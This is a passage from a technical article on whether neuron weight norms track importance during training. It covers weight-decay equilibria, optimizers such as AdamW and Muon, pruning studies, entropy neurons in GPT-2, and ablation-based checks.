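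The formula doesn't include the loss or the size of the gradient. AdamW takes nearly the same size step for a neuron with tiny gradients as for one with gradients a thousand times larger, unless the tiny gradients are so small that the constant in Adam's denominator matters. Two scale-invariant neurons with the same number of inputs should therefore reach the same norm, even if the network needs only one of them.

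### What happens when the learning rate changes

The squared norm approaches equilibrium exponentially, with the remaining distance falling to 37% after $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. In the example, this takes about 17,000 steps. Suppose the neuron has reached 1.22 when someone cuts the learning rate to 0.0001. The equilibrium norm falls to 0.71, and the weights approach it more slowly because each step now removes a smaller fraction:

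| Steps after the cut | Norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.93 |
| 150,000 | 0.74 |

When a change in the learning rate shrinks the norms, the plot looks like a network gradually losing a feature. Every scale-invariant neuron in the layer would shrink in the same way, though, so plotting the learning rate beneath the norms makes the cause easy to recognise. The learning rate also shifted the peaks of decoder norms in the readout experiments by He and colleagues.

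Most training runs lower the learning rate continuously, so the norms may never reach equilibrium. When Kosson and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, with such a schedule, its weights could not shrink fast enough near the end to follow the falling equilibrium norm. In a small translation model, weight decay was too weak for training to reach equilibrium at all. In these runs, the final norm also depends on the starting norm and the length of training.

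Gradient norms can also rise when the network has nothing new to learn. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that at equilibrium, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$, with both norms adjusted for Adam's rescaling. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore raises this ratio by 73%.

### Optimizers for which gradient size still matters

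Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum does not divide out the gradient's size. Without momentum, the balance for a scale-invariant neuron is $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2=\eta^2G^2/\|w\|^2$, where $G$ is the typical size of the gradient when the weight vector has length 1. Kosson and colleagues' formula with momentum $\alpha$ is

$$\|w\|=\left(\frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda(1-\alpha)}\right)^{1/4}$$

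A neuron with gradients four times as large ends up with twice the weight norm. The norm therefore carries information about the neuron, but much of that information may be about gradient noise. If a neuron's gradients vary widely between batches and mostly cancel over time, its norm will be large even though its direction makes little progress.

The original way of combining Adam with weight decay adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, so the equilibrium norm also depends on the gradient's size. It rises with the cube root of the gradient's size for scale-invariant weights and with the square root for other weights. The square-root rule may help explain why neurons with larger gradients stayed in use in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which used this version of Adam without normalization layers.

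### How well real networks match

Kosson and colleagues measured the norm of the weights and the angle by which they rotated at each step. They trained ResNet-50 on photographs using SGD with momentum, and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 using weight standardization, which normalizes each neuron's weights directly and makes every neuron scale-invariant. With a constant learning rate, the rotation angle settled close to the predicted value in every scale-invariant layer of both models.

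For AdamW, the predicted norms closely matched the measured norms of two individual filters, the convolutional equivalent of neurons, in a ResNet-20 after an initial period, even in a version without normalization. The predictions were less accurate but still reasonable for an unmodified GPT-2, whose gradients had a small but persistent component along the weights that partly counteracted the decay.

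A gradient component along the weights acts like extra decay, positive or negative. If the effective decay is $\lambda_e$, the norm settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/\lambda_e}$ times its predicted value. A neuron with twice the predicted norm would have an effective decay of $\lambda/4$, so the gradient would be cancelling three quarters of the shrinkage. For weights that are not scale-invariant, this excess over the predicted norm is more informative than the norm itself, because it suggests that a longer vector lowers the loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, since gradients that stay correlated from step to step can also raise the norm.

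The evidence for the equilibrium is strongest for layer averages. In an image network with layer normalization, Kosson and colleagues found that the weight vectors of neurons in the same layer rotated at clearly different speeds, and that weight standardization removed most of the differences. It therefore makes sense to calculate the equilibrium as a baseline and still check individual neurons against it.

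They also trained VGG-13, an image network without normalization. For one of the two weight vectors they plotted, the component along the weights was small and the norm behaved almost as it would with normalization. For the other, the component began near zero and grew large later in training, which they attribute to the network increasing its outputs after learning to classify the training data.

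### Growth after the data are fitted

With squared error, a neuron stops growing when its output reaches the target. Classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy, which has no such stopping point. For two classes, the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct class's score minus the other's. Raising $z$ from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045 without changing the predicted class.

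A balanced neuron that points towards its only example, an input of length 1, contributes its squared norm to $z$. Under gradient flow, $z$ follows $\dot z=2z/(1+e^z)$. If the norm starts small, $z$ reaches about 9.8 after 1,000 units of time and 12.3 after 10,000. The neuron's norm rises from 3.1 to 3.5 over the last 9,000 units, although it learns nothing new in that time.

Increasing the norm of a network's weights without changing their direction can make all its outputs larger. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the outputs by $1.1^3\approx1.33$. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* calls this kind of change naïve loss minimization. In networks trained on modular addition, the updates quickly aligned with the direction of this change once training accuracy reached 100%. The cosine similarity between the two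 rose to 0.9 in the output layer, compared with 0 for a scale-invariant neuron under plain gradient descent. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the embedding and readout matrices but was also substantial in the feed-forward weights.

Rounding error, which is unrelated to learning, can also stop this growth. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the correct score exceeds all the others by about 16, the computer can round the loss on that example to exactly zero, and the gradient for the correct class vanishes. In the modular-addition networks, test accuracy stopped improving when this began to happen, which was later with 64-bit arithmetic. Without weight decay, a plateau in the norms at this point would reflect rounding error.

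The same experiments tested whether the scaling delayed generalization by using an optimizer that removes the part of each gradient pointing along the current weights. Networks trained this way generalized without the usual delay, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. The networks therefore did not need the suppressed growth to learn the task, and that growth seems to have slowed their learning.

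### Norm growth in T5

Weight norms also grow during training in large models, but the cause may be different. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) measured norms at 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the encoder weights grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Norms grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones, but followed the same curve.

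T5's weight norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$ during training, where $t$ is the training step. If the updates had mostly pointed along the weights, as in naïve loss minimization, the model of norm growth predicts an increase of up to $e^{\sqrt t}$ under T5's learning-rate schedule, much faster than observed. Updates perpendicular to the weights and of roughly constant length would make the squared norm grow in proportion to $t$, which matches the observed growth. The cosine similarity between updates and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly zero, which also favours the perpendicular explanation.

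The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence for the perpendicular explanation than it appears, because the weight vector is much longer than an update. If an update is one hundredth as long as the weights, a cosine of only 0.005 contributes as much to the growth as the entire perpendicular part of the update. The shape of the curve is therefore better evidence. If the explanation is right, T5's growth mainly reflects accumulated movement, as it does for scale-invariant weights.

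The weight norms of smaller transformers also grew under ordinary levels of weight decay, and only unusually strong decay prevented this. The equilibrium formula also predicts growth under ordinary decay. These models used PyTorch's default AdamW settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. With these settings, a typical weight has an equilibrium size of $\sqrt{0.001/0.02}\approx0.22$, about ten times its default starting size in a neuron with 768 inputs.

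Uniform growth can still change what a transformer computes. Attention uses a softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1, and scaling up the scores concentrates these shares on the highest-scoring tokens. To see how far this had gone, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of trained models by 1,000. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, another language model, the activations kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. These models were already close to the limit of endless growth, so further uniform growth would change little.

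### Muon and norm-constrained optimizers

Muon, which many developers of large language models now use instead of AdamW, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the matrix's recent gradients and then sets all the singular values of that average to 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. As with AdamW, the size of the update does not depend on the size of the gradient.

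The effect on individual neurons depends on the matrix's shape. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, every neuron's update has the same length before any scaling of the whole matrix. A feed-forward layer often has four times as many neurons as inputs. The squared update lengths then average a quarter but can differ between neurons, so some neurons can grow faster than others.

Researchers disagree about how far the equilibrium account applies to Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) objects that Muon's updates need not be perpendicular to the weights, even when the gradients are. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the gradients are pure random noise, which makes the updates perpendicular on average. Their result is a useful approximation, but real gradients also contain signal, which may break the assumption.

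*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with weight decay solves an optimization problem that bounds the largest singular value of each weight matrix. If the weight decay is $\lambda$ and each update has a largest singular value of 1, neither the matrix's largest singular value nor any neuron's norm can grow past $1/\lambda$. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10, which is usually too high to determine where a norm settles.

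Changing how weight decay scales with the learning rate can also make norms less sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Thinking Machines Lab trained a large model called Inkling using Muon with a decay per step proportional to $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$, and reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across training runs of different lengths. This may be because growth from updates and shrinkage from decay are then both proportional to $\eta^2$, so the learning rate cancels when they balance. A falling norm in such a model would be less likely to result from the schedule.

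Other methods fix the norm directly. Wen and colleagues' Hyperball rescales each attention and feed-forward matrix to its initial Frobenius norm after every step. They estimate that, in models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20 to 30% more training tokens to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball. They left embeddings and gains unconstrained because their magnitudes can be meaningful.

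Under Hyperball, individual norms can still change, but one neuron's growth forces others to shrink. Suppose a matrix has 100 neurons with norms of 1, and ten of them grow to 2.5. To keep the Frobenius norm at 10, the other ninety must shrink to about 0.65 on average, even if they received no gradient. Ratios between neurons' norms are safer to interpret, because the rescaling multiplies every neuron's weights by the same factor.

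*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes each hidden matrix's largest singular value instead. That caps each neuron's norm without fixing the total, so one neuron's norm can grow without the others shrinking. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) includes a stricter variant that fixes the norm of every row, with or without a learned gain.

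### What remains when every vector has the same length

Kosson and colleagues tested whether networks need their weight norms to change. They modified AdamW to hold each neuron's norm constant and rotate its weights at the equilibrium rate. ResNet-20 reached 92.4% accuracy on small colour images, compared with 92.2% for ordinary AdamW, and GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with both methods. The GPT-2 runs included a learned gain for each neuron, so the network could still adjust its neurons' strengths, but the weight norms would not have reflected those adjustments.

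The normalized transformer applies this idea to the whole architecture. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) rescales the embeddings and all the vectors in the attention and feed-forward matrices to length 1 after each training step. It also replaces the usual normalization layers by rescaling the hidden state to length 1, so each dot product between a weight vector and the hidden state is a cosine between $-1$ and 1. It uses no weight decay. In models with up to one billion parameters, this method reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 4 to 20, depending on the length of the text, although each step took longer. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the approach to models that combine transformers with other architectures.

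In nGPT, the weight vectors for a feed-forward neuron's linear branch, gate and output all have length 1, so two learned numbers set its strength instead. The first, $s_u$, multiplies the linear branch, and the second, $s_\nu$, controls how sharply the gate switches on. The model rescales the whole block's output to length 1, so doubling $s_u$ for every neuron changes nothing, and only a neuron's $s_u$ relative to the others in its layer matters.

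One also has to log the scales that the model actually uses, not just the stored parameters. nGPT stores some scales as smaller numbers and multiplies them by a constant in each forward pass, which adjusts how fast Adam changes the scales. For example, the scale on each token's output score is the stored number times $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width of the model. At a width of 1,024, a stored value of 0.03 gives a scale of about 1.

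Direction is the other remaining signal, but weights turn even when they are learning nothing. At the AdamW settings in the earlier example, with the usual momentum of 0.9, noise turns a neuron at equilibrium by about 0.1 degrees per step. These turns accumulate, and in the random-walk model the cosine between the neuron's current and earlier weights falls as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, reaching 0.74 after 10,000 steps and 0.22 after 50,000. If a neuron still has a cosine of 0.9 after 50,000 steps, something in the gradient is probably keeping its direction stable. This comparison can show that training is maintaining a feature even when the neuron's norm has stayed constant.

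## Whether a large norm predicts a large effect on the output

A neuron's effect on the output depends on its inputs as well as its weights. Suppose a neuron has an incoming norm of 1.0 and its inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its dot product $w\cdot x$ then has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a second neuron has a norm of only 0.2 but its inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, its dot product has a standard deviation of 2, twenty times that of the first neuron.

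### Correcting for the size of the inputs

The corrected measure weights the vector by the covariance matrix of its inputs, $\Sigma$, which holds each input's variance and how each pair varies together:

$$\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}$$

A neuron's signal, the standard deviation of $w\cdot x$ over the data, equals the ordinary norm of $w$ when the inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Correlations between inputs can matter as much as their scale. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the weights $(1,1)$ give a signal of 1.95 and the weights $(1,-1)$ give 0.45, though both vectors have norm 1.41.

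In ordinary regression, the size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the input by 1,000, so the model needs a weight one thousandth as large to make the same prediction. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) points out that statisticians therefore normalize each variable before they use the size of its coefficient to judge its importance. The inputs to a hidden layer are rarely normalized in this way.

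The scale of a neuron's inputs also changes during training. If the previous layer's outputs double between two checkpoints, the neuron's signal doubles while its norm stays the same, so one has to measure $\Sigma$ again at each checkpoint. Unlike the norm, the corrected measure does not change when someone rescales a neuron in the previous layer, because the larger input and the smaller weight cancel. One still has to combine it with the norm of the outgoing weights, because the neuron itself can be rescaled too.

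### What pruning experiments found

Most tests of norm as a measure of importance come from pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. If a small norm means a small effect, removing the neurons with the smallest norms should do little damage. The best-known experiments are several years old, but their designs still distinguish well between the main possibilities.

In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), Li, Kadav and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer of image networks by their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute weights. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they removed the half of the filters with the smallest norms from the first convolutional layer and from each of the last six, which eliminated 64% of the network's parameters. After 40 epochs of retraining, the error was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% for the original network.

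Retraining lets the remaining filters take over the work of the missing ones, so this result alone is weak evidence about the norm. The controls are more informative. Removing the filters with the smallest norms hurt accuracy less than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer when 90% of its filters were removed. Removing the largest filters first made accuracy drop quickly. Ranking by L2 norm gave almost the same results as ranking by L1 norm.

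The norm's success here is surprising, because Li and colleagues placed batch normalization after every convolutional layer, which cancels the effect of each filter's norm on the output. Weight decay may explain it. If training reduces a filter's gain to nearly zero, the filter's weights receive almost no gradient and decay shrinks them. A small norm would then indicate a small gain.

Li and colleagues also compared the norm with rankings based on the filters' outputs for real images. The norm did better than four of these rankings. A fifth, based on the standard deviation of the outputs, matched or beat the norm until about 60% of the filters had been removed. They measured these outputs before batch normalization, so the scale of the outputs was as arbitrary as the norm. The comparison therefore does not show how the norm would fare against outputs measured after normalization.

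Ye and colleagues objected to the assumption behind this method because, as covered earlier, rescaling and batch normalization let norms change without changing the function. They used the gains instead of the norms. After each training step, they moved every gain a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero if it would have crossed. A channel with a gain of zero has a constant output, so they could remove it and add the constant to the next layer's biases. In a small image network, this cut the parameters from about 2.0 million to 310,000, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.0 to 89.5%.

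Ye and colleagues showed that pruning by gain can work well, but not that gains rank neurons better than norms do. They reduced a ResNet-101 to 17.3 million parameters with an error of 25.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared it with the ResNet-34 that Li and colleagues had pruned by norm, which had 19.3 million parameters and an error of 27.8%. But ResNet-34 already had an error of 26.8% before pruning, so the difference could come from the starting network. A fair test would apply both rankings to the same trained network.

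### Input size in large language models

Input size matters especially in large language models because a few dimensions of their hidden states can be about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a pruning method called Wanda that takes this into account. It scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

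$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|$$

where $\|X_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over a sample of text. Setting the weight to zero changes the neuron's dot product by $w_{ij}x_j$ on each token, so $S_{ij}^2$ is the total squared change over the sample.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in every linear layer of LLaMA-7B, except the embedding and the readout, without retraining. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 when they removed the smallest weights in each layer, and to 7.26 when they chose the weights with Wanda. The gap was smaller in the 65-billion-parameter version, where perplexity rose from 3.56 to 5.90 when they removed the smallest weights and to 4.57 with Wanda.

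They also varied which weights competed with one another for removal:

| Score | All weights in a layer | Weights into the same neuron | Weights from the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| Magnitude times input size | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Weights from the same input all have the same $\|X_j\|$, so both scores rank them identically. Comparing weights only with others from the same input brought magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86 without using any data about the inputs. Much of the original damage therefore seems to have come from comparing weights whose inputs differed in size. The change may also have helped by guaranteeing that half the weights from every large input survived.

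Two more recent papers repeat this account for individual weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) says magnitude pruning is effective for smaller networks but poor for large ones. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, gives the same reason for Wanda's advantage.

Whole neurons may be easier to rank by magnitude than individual weights. Summing the squared Wanda scores of a neuron's incoming weights and dividing by the number of tokens gives $\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2]$, which is the square of the corrected norm if the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so the ordinary and corrected norms rank them in the same order if their weights are distributed over those inputs in similar proportions. The rankings differ when some neurons have much of their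 weight on the very large inputs and others have almost none there. For example, a neuron with a norm of 0.1 and a weight of 0.05 on an input of size 100 receives a signal of about 5 from that input alone, while a neuron with a norm of 1 spread over independent inputs of size 1 receives a signal of about 1.

### Neuron strength as a selection rule during training

Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, used weight size during training to choose which inputs to keep. They trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones, using only a small fraction of the possible connections. They defined an input's strength as the sum of its absolute outgoing weights, then kept the $K$ strongest inputs.

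On images of handwritten digits, the strengths formed a random pattern at first, but within a few epochs the pixels near the centre, where the digits are, became the strongest. On eight datasets, the selected inputs gave the best or second-best accuracy for classification and clustering in almost every comparison with other selection methods.

This is a favourable case for weight size because each input neuron corresponds to one known pixel, so nobody has to work out what the neuron represents. The training method may also have amplified the differences in weight size between inputs. After each epoch, it removed the connections with the smallest weights and added new ones at random, so inputs with larger weights kept more of their connections. Classification accuracy measures how much information the chosen pixels contain, which is closer to decodability than to their effect on the autoencoder's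 output.

Riedel and Segev (2024), in *Neural Network Structure Simplification by Assessing Evolution in Node Weight Magnitude*, counted the epochs for which a neuron's weights kept the same magnitude, within a tolerance, and used this count to decide which neurons a simpler network needed. They report that convolutional networks tended to add influential neurons early in training. A stable magnitude doesn't by itself show that a neuron is influential, though, because without weight decay an inactive ReLU neuron's weights also stay constant.

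### Large-norm neurons in GPT-2

Universal neurons typically have large norms, which is some evidence that large norms and importance are associated in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found only 1,253 of these neurons in one GPT2-medium model. The neurons also had large negative biases, so most of them were rarely active. A rarely active neuron can have a large effect on a few tokens and none on the rest, so its average effect could be smaller than that of a constantly active neuron with half its norm.

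When Gurnee and colleagues instead started from the neurons with the largest norms, they found most of them "relatively uninteresting", though they had expected them to be especially interesting. Most responded mainly to the token that marks the beginning of a text. This describes what the neurons represent, and they could still have a large effect on the output.

The neuron with the fifteenth-largest norm was more unusual. It was in the final layer, where a neuron can affect only the readout's scores for possible next tokens. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues multiplied its outgoing weights by the readout matrix, they found that it favoured particular tokens less than any other neuron in the model did.

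They suspected the neuron acted through the final normalization layer. When they forced its activation to higher values, the normalization layer divided the hidden state by a much larger number. The model's predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called the neuron an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution.

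*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. The hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the readout matrix barely responds to about a dozen directions in that space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the hidden state longer, so the normalization layer shrinks everything else.

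For example, suppose the hidden state has a length of 10, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of the same length that has no direct effect on the token scores. The total length becomes 14.1, so normalization now shrinks every token's score by a factor of 1.41. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differed by 2, the difference falls to 1.41. The probability of the preferred token then drops from 88% to 80%, but it still ranks first.

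To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization layer's scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale fixed, and in some cases most of it disappeared. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism is not limited to GPT-2.

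In this case, the large norm went with a real effect that we would have missed by using a common shortcut, multiplying the outgoing weights by the readout. But Stolfo and colleagues chose the entropy neurons partly for their large norms, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a large norm goes with a large effect. The experiment does show that a neuron's norm can grow because the neuron adjusts the model's confidence, without favouring any particular answer.

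The removal experiment in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tested five small GPT-2 models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Removal damaged predictions at every stage, most of all in the first layer. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The experiment did not record norms, so it does not show whether they were related to these effects.

In the same paper, removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly had little effect on the models' predictions. This result needs independent confirmation. If it is right, most feed-forward neurons in these models are nearly dispensable, and any ranking of them by effect would be mostly noise.

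### When norms follow the frequency of the data

Norms can also reflect how often a feature occurs in the training data. The clearest evidence comes from the last layer of image classifiers, where each class has its own weight vector and the class's score is the dot product of that vector with the image's representation. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class. Classes with more images tended to have larger weight norms.

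The network recognised 65.9% of test images from classes with more than 100 training images, but only 7.7% from classes with fewer than 20. To test whether it had learned the features of the rare classes, Kang and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer, sampling every class equally often. The norms became almost equal, and accuracy on the rare classes rose to 27.0%. The representation had therefore contained more information about these classes than the original last layer used, so their small norms were a poor guide to how well they could be decoded.

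Kang and colleagues also changed the norms without any retraining, by dividing each class's weight vector by a power of its own norm:

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|^{\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau=0$ leaves the weight vectors unchanged, and $\tau=1$ gives every vector a norm of 1. Suppose the weight vector for a common class has a norm of 2 and the vector for a rare class has a norm of 1. An image's representation has a norm of 1, and its cosine similarity is 0.5 with the common class's vector and 0.8 with the rare class's vector. The original scores are 1.0 and 0.8, so the network predicts the common class. With $\tau=0.5$, the scores are 0.71 and 0.8, so it predicts the rare class.

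This correction raised overall accuracy from 44.4 to 49.4%. On a dataset of scenes with a similar imbalance, it raised accuracy on rare classes from 8.2 to 31.8% and reduced it on common ones from 45.7 to 37.8%. The correction didn't change the directions of the weight vectors, so the norms themselves influenced which classes the network chose. In this layer, a larger norm does mean a larger effect on the output, but the effect partly reflects the mix of training images and can make the predictions worse.

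*Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) plots the same pattern for an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) discusses it for networks that locate objects in images. If the data mix changes partway through training, some norms may therefore rise or fall because certain examples have become more or less common. Plotting each class's frequency alongside its norm would make this easy to spot.

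### Several features in one neuron

If a neuron carries several features, its norm combines their strengths into one number, so it cannot show which features have grown or shrunk, as in the toy model. Correcting for input size doesn't help, because the corrected norm is still one number.

Removing the neuron has a similar limitation, since it removes all the neuron's features together. Suppose one feature occurs on 10% of tokens and another on 0.1%, and removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on tokens that contain either. The common feature then accounts for 0.05 of the increase in average loss, and the rare one for 0.0005. If the neuron stopped representing the rare feature, the average increase would shrink by only about 1%. Measuring the increase separately on tokens that contain each feature would reveal the change, but this requires already knowing which features to look for.

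Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to respond to the same thing, including 105 that responded to the beginning of a text. They wondered why the model did not use one neuron with a larger outgoing norm instead. Very few of these neurons had nearly identical weights, so they suggested that the neurons might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. Another possibility was that the neurons made partly independent errors and were more reliable together. In either case, the norm of a single neuron would understate the strength of the shared feature.

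### Comparing norms with ablation at each checkpoint

Anyone with a series of checkpoints can test how well norms predict effects in their own model by removing neurons one at a time (ablation) and comparing the neurons' ranking by effect on the output with their ranking by norm. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, is a convenient choice. Sampling 200 neurons at random from each layer means 2,400 ablations per checkpoint. With 25,600 tokens for each ablation, the model has to process about 61 million tokens per checkpoint, which should take a modern graphics processor a few hours at most.

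For each sampled neuron, one would record three measures of size:

1. The incoming norm times the outgoing norm, with any gain multiplied into the incoming weights.
2. The corrected incoming norm, $\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$, times the outgoing norm.
3. The standard deviation of the neuron's activation times the outgoing norm.

The third measure also accounts for the bias and the activation function, so it would be low for a neuron that almost never fires. It is the square root of the score that *Causal Mechanism Reduction* uses for pruning. If the second measure predicts effects much better than the first, input size was the main problem with the first. If only the third predicts them well, the biases matter too.

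How a neuron is removed can change the result. If a neuron's activation is always 5, setting it to zero would make the neuron look important, even though a change to the next layer's bias could replace it. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the activation to its average instead.

Whether a large norm predicts a large effect also depends on how the effect is measured. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower the model's confidence raise the loss when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong. These changes can cancel in a simple average, so it is better to average the absolute change in loss on each token. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of predicted probabilities has moved.

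One can then calculate the rank correlation between each measure and the effect, separately for each layer and checkpoint. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and is near 0 if they are unrelated. With 200 neurons, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction.

Noise in the measured effects limits how high the correlation between norm and effect can be. To estimate this limit, one can split the tokens in half and rank the neurons by effect in each half. If the two rankings have a correlation of 0.6, even a perfect measure of effect size would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the ranking from all the tokens, so 0.8 would be close to the best possible result.

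Norm curves are usually used to track how a neuron's strength changes over time, and this use isn't justified just because norm and effect rank the neurons in the same order at every checkpoint. Suppose one neuron's norm falls from 2.0 to 1.8 while its effect rises from 1.0 to 1.2, and another's norm falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while its effect rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The rankings agree at both checkpoints, even though both norms fell while both effects rose. One should therefore also compare the change in each neuron's norm with the change in its effect, using logarithms so that equal proportional changes count equally for strong and weak neurons.

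Ablating one neuron at a time can underestimate the importance of neurons that have backups. If two neurons carry the same feature and the later layers need only one of them, removing either does little damage, even though removing both may do a lot. *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles* (2020) scored the filters of image networks by switching off random sets of them and measuring the change in loss. A similar procedure at each checkpoint would test a neuron both with and without its backups. If a neuron with a large norm has a small effect when ablated alone but a large effect in these random groups, then the norm correctly indicated its importance and the single ablation underestimated it.
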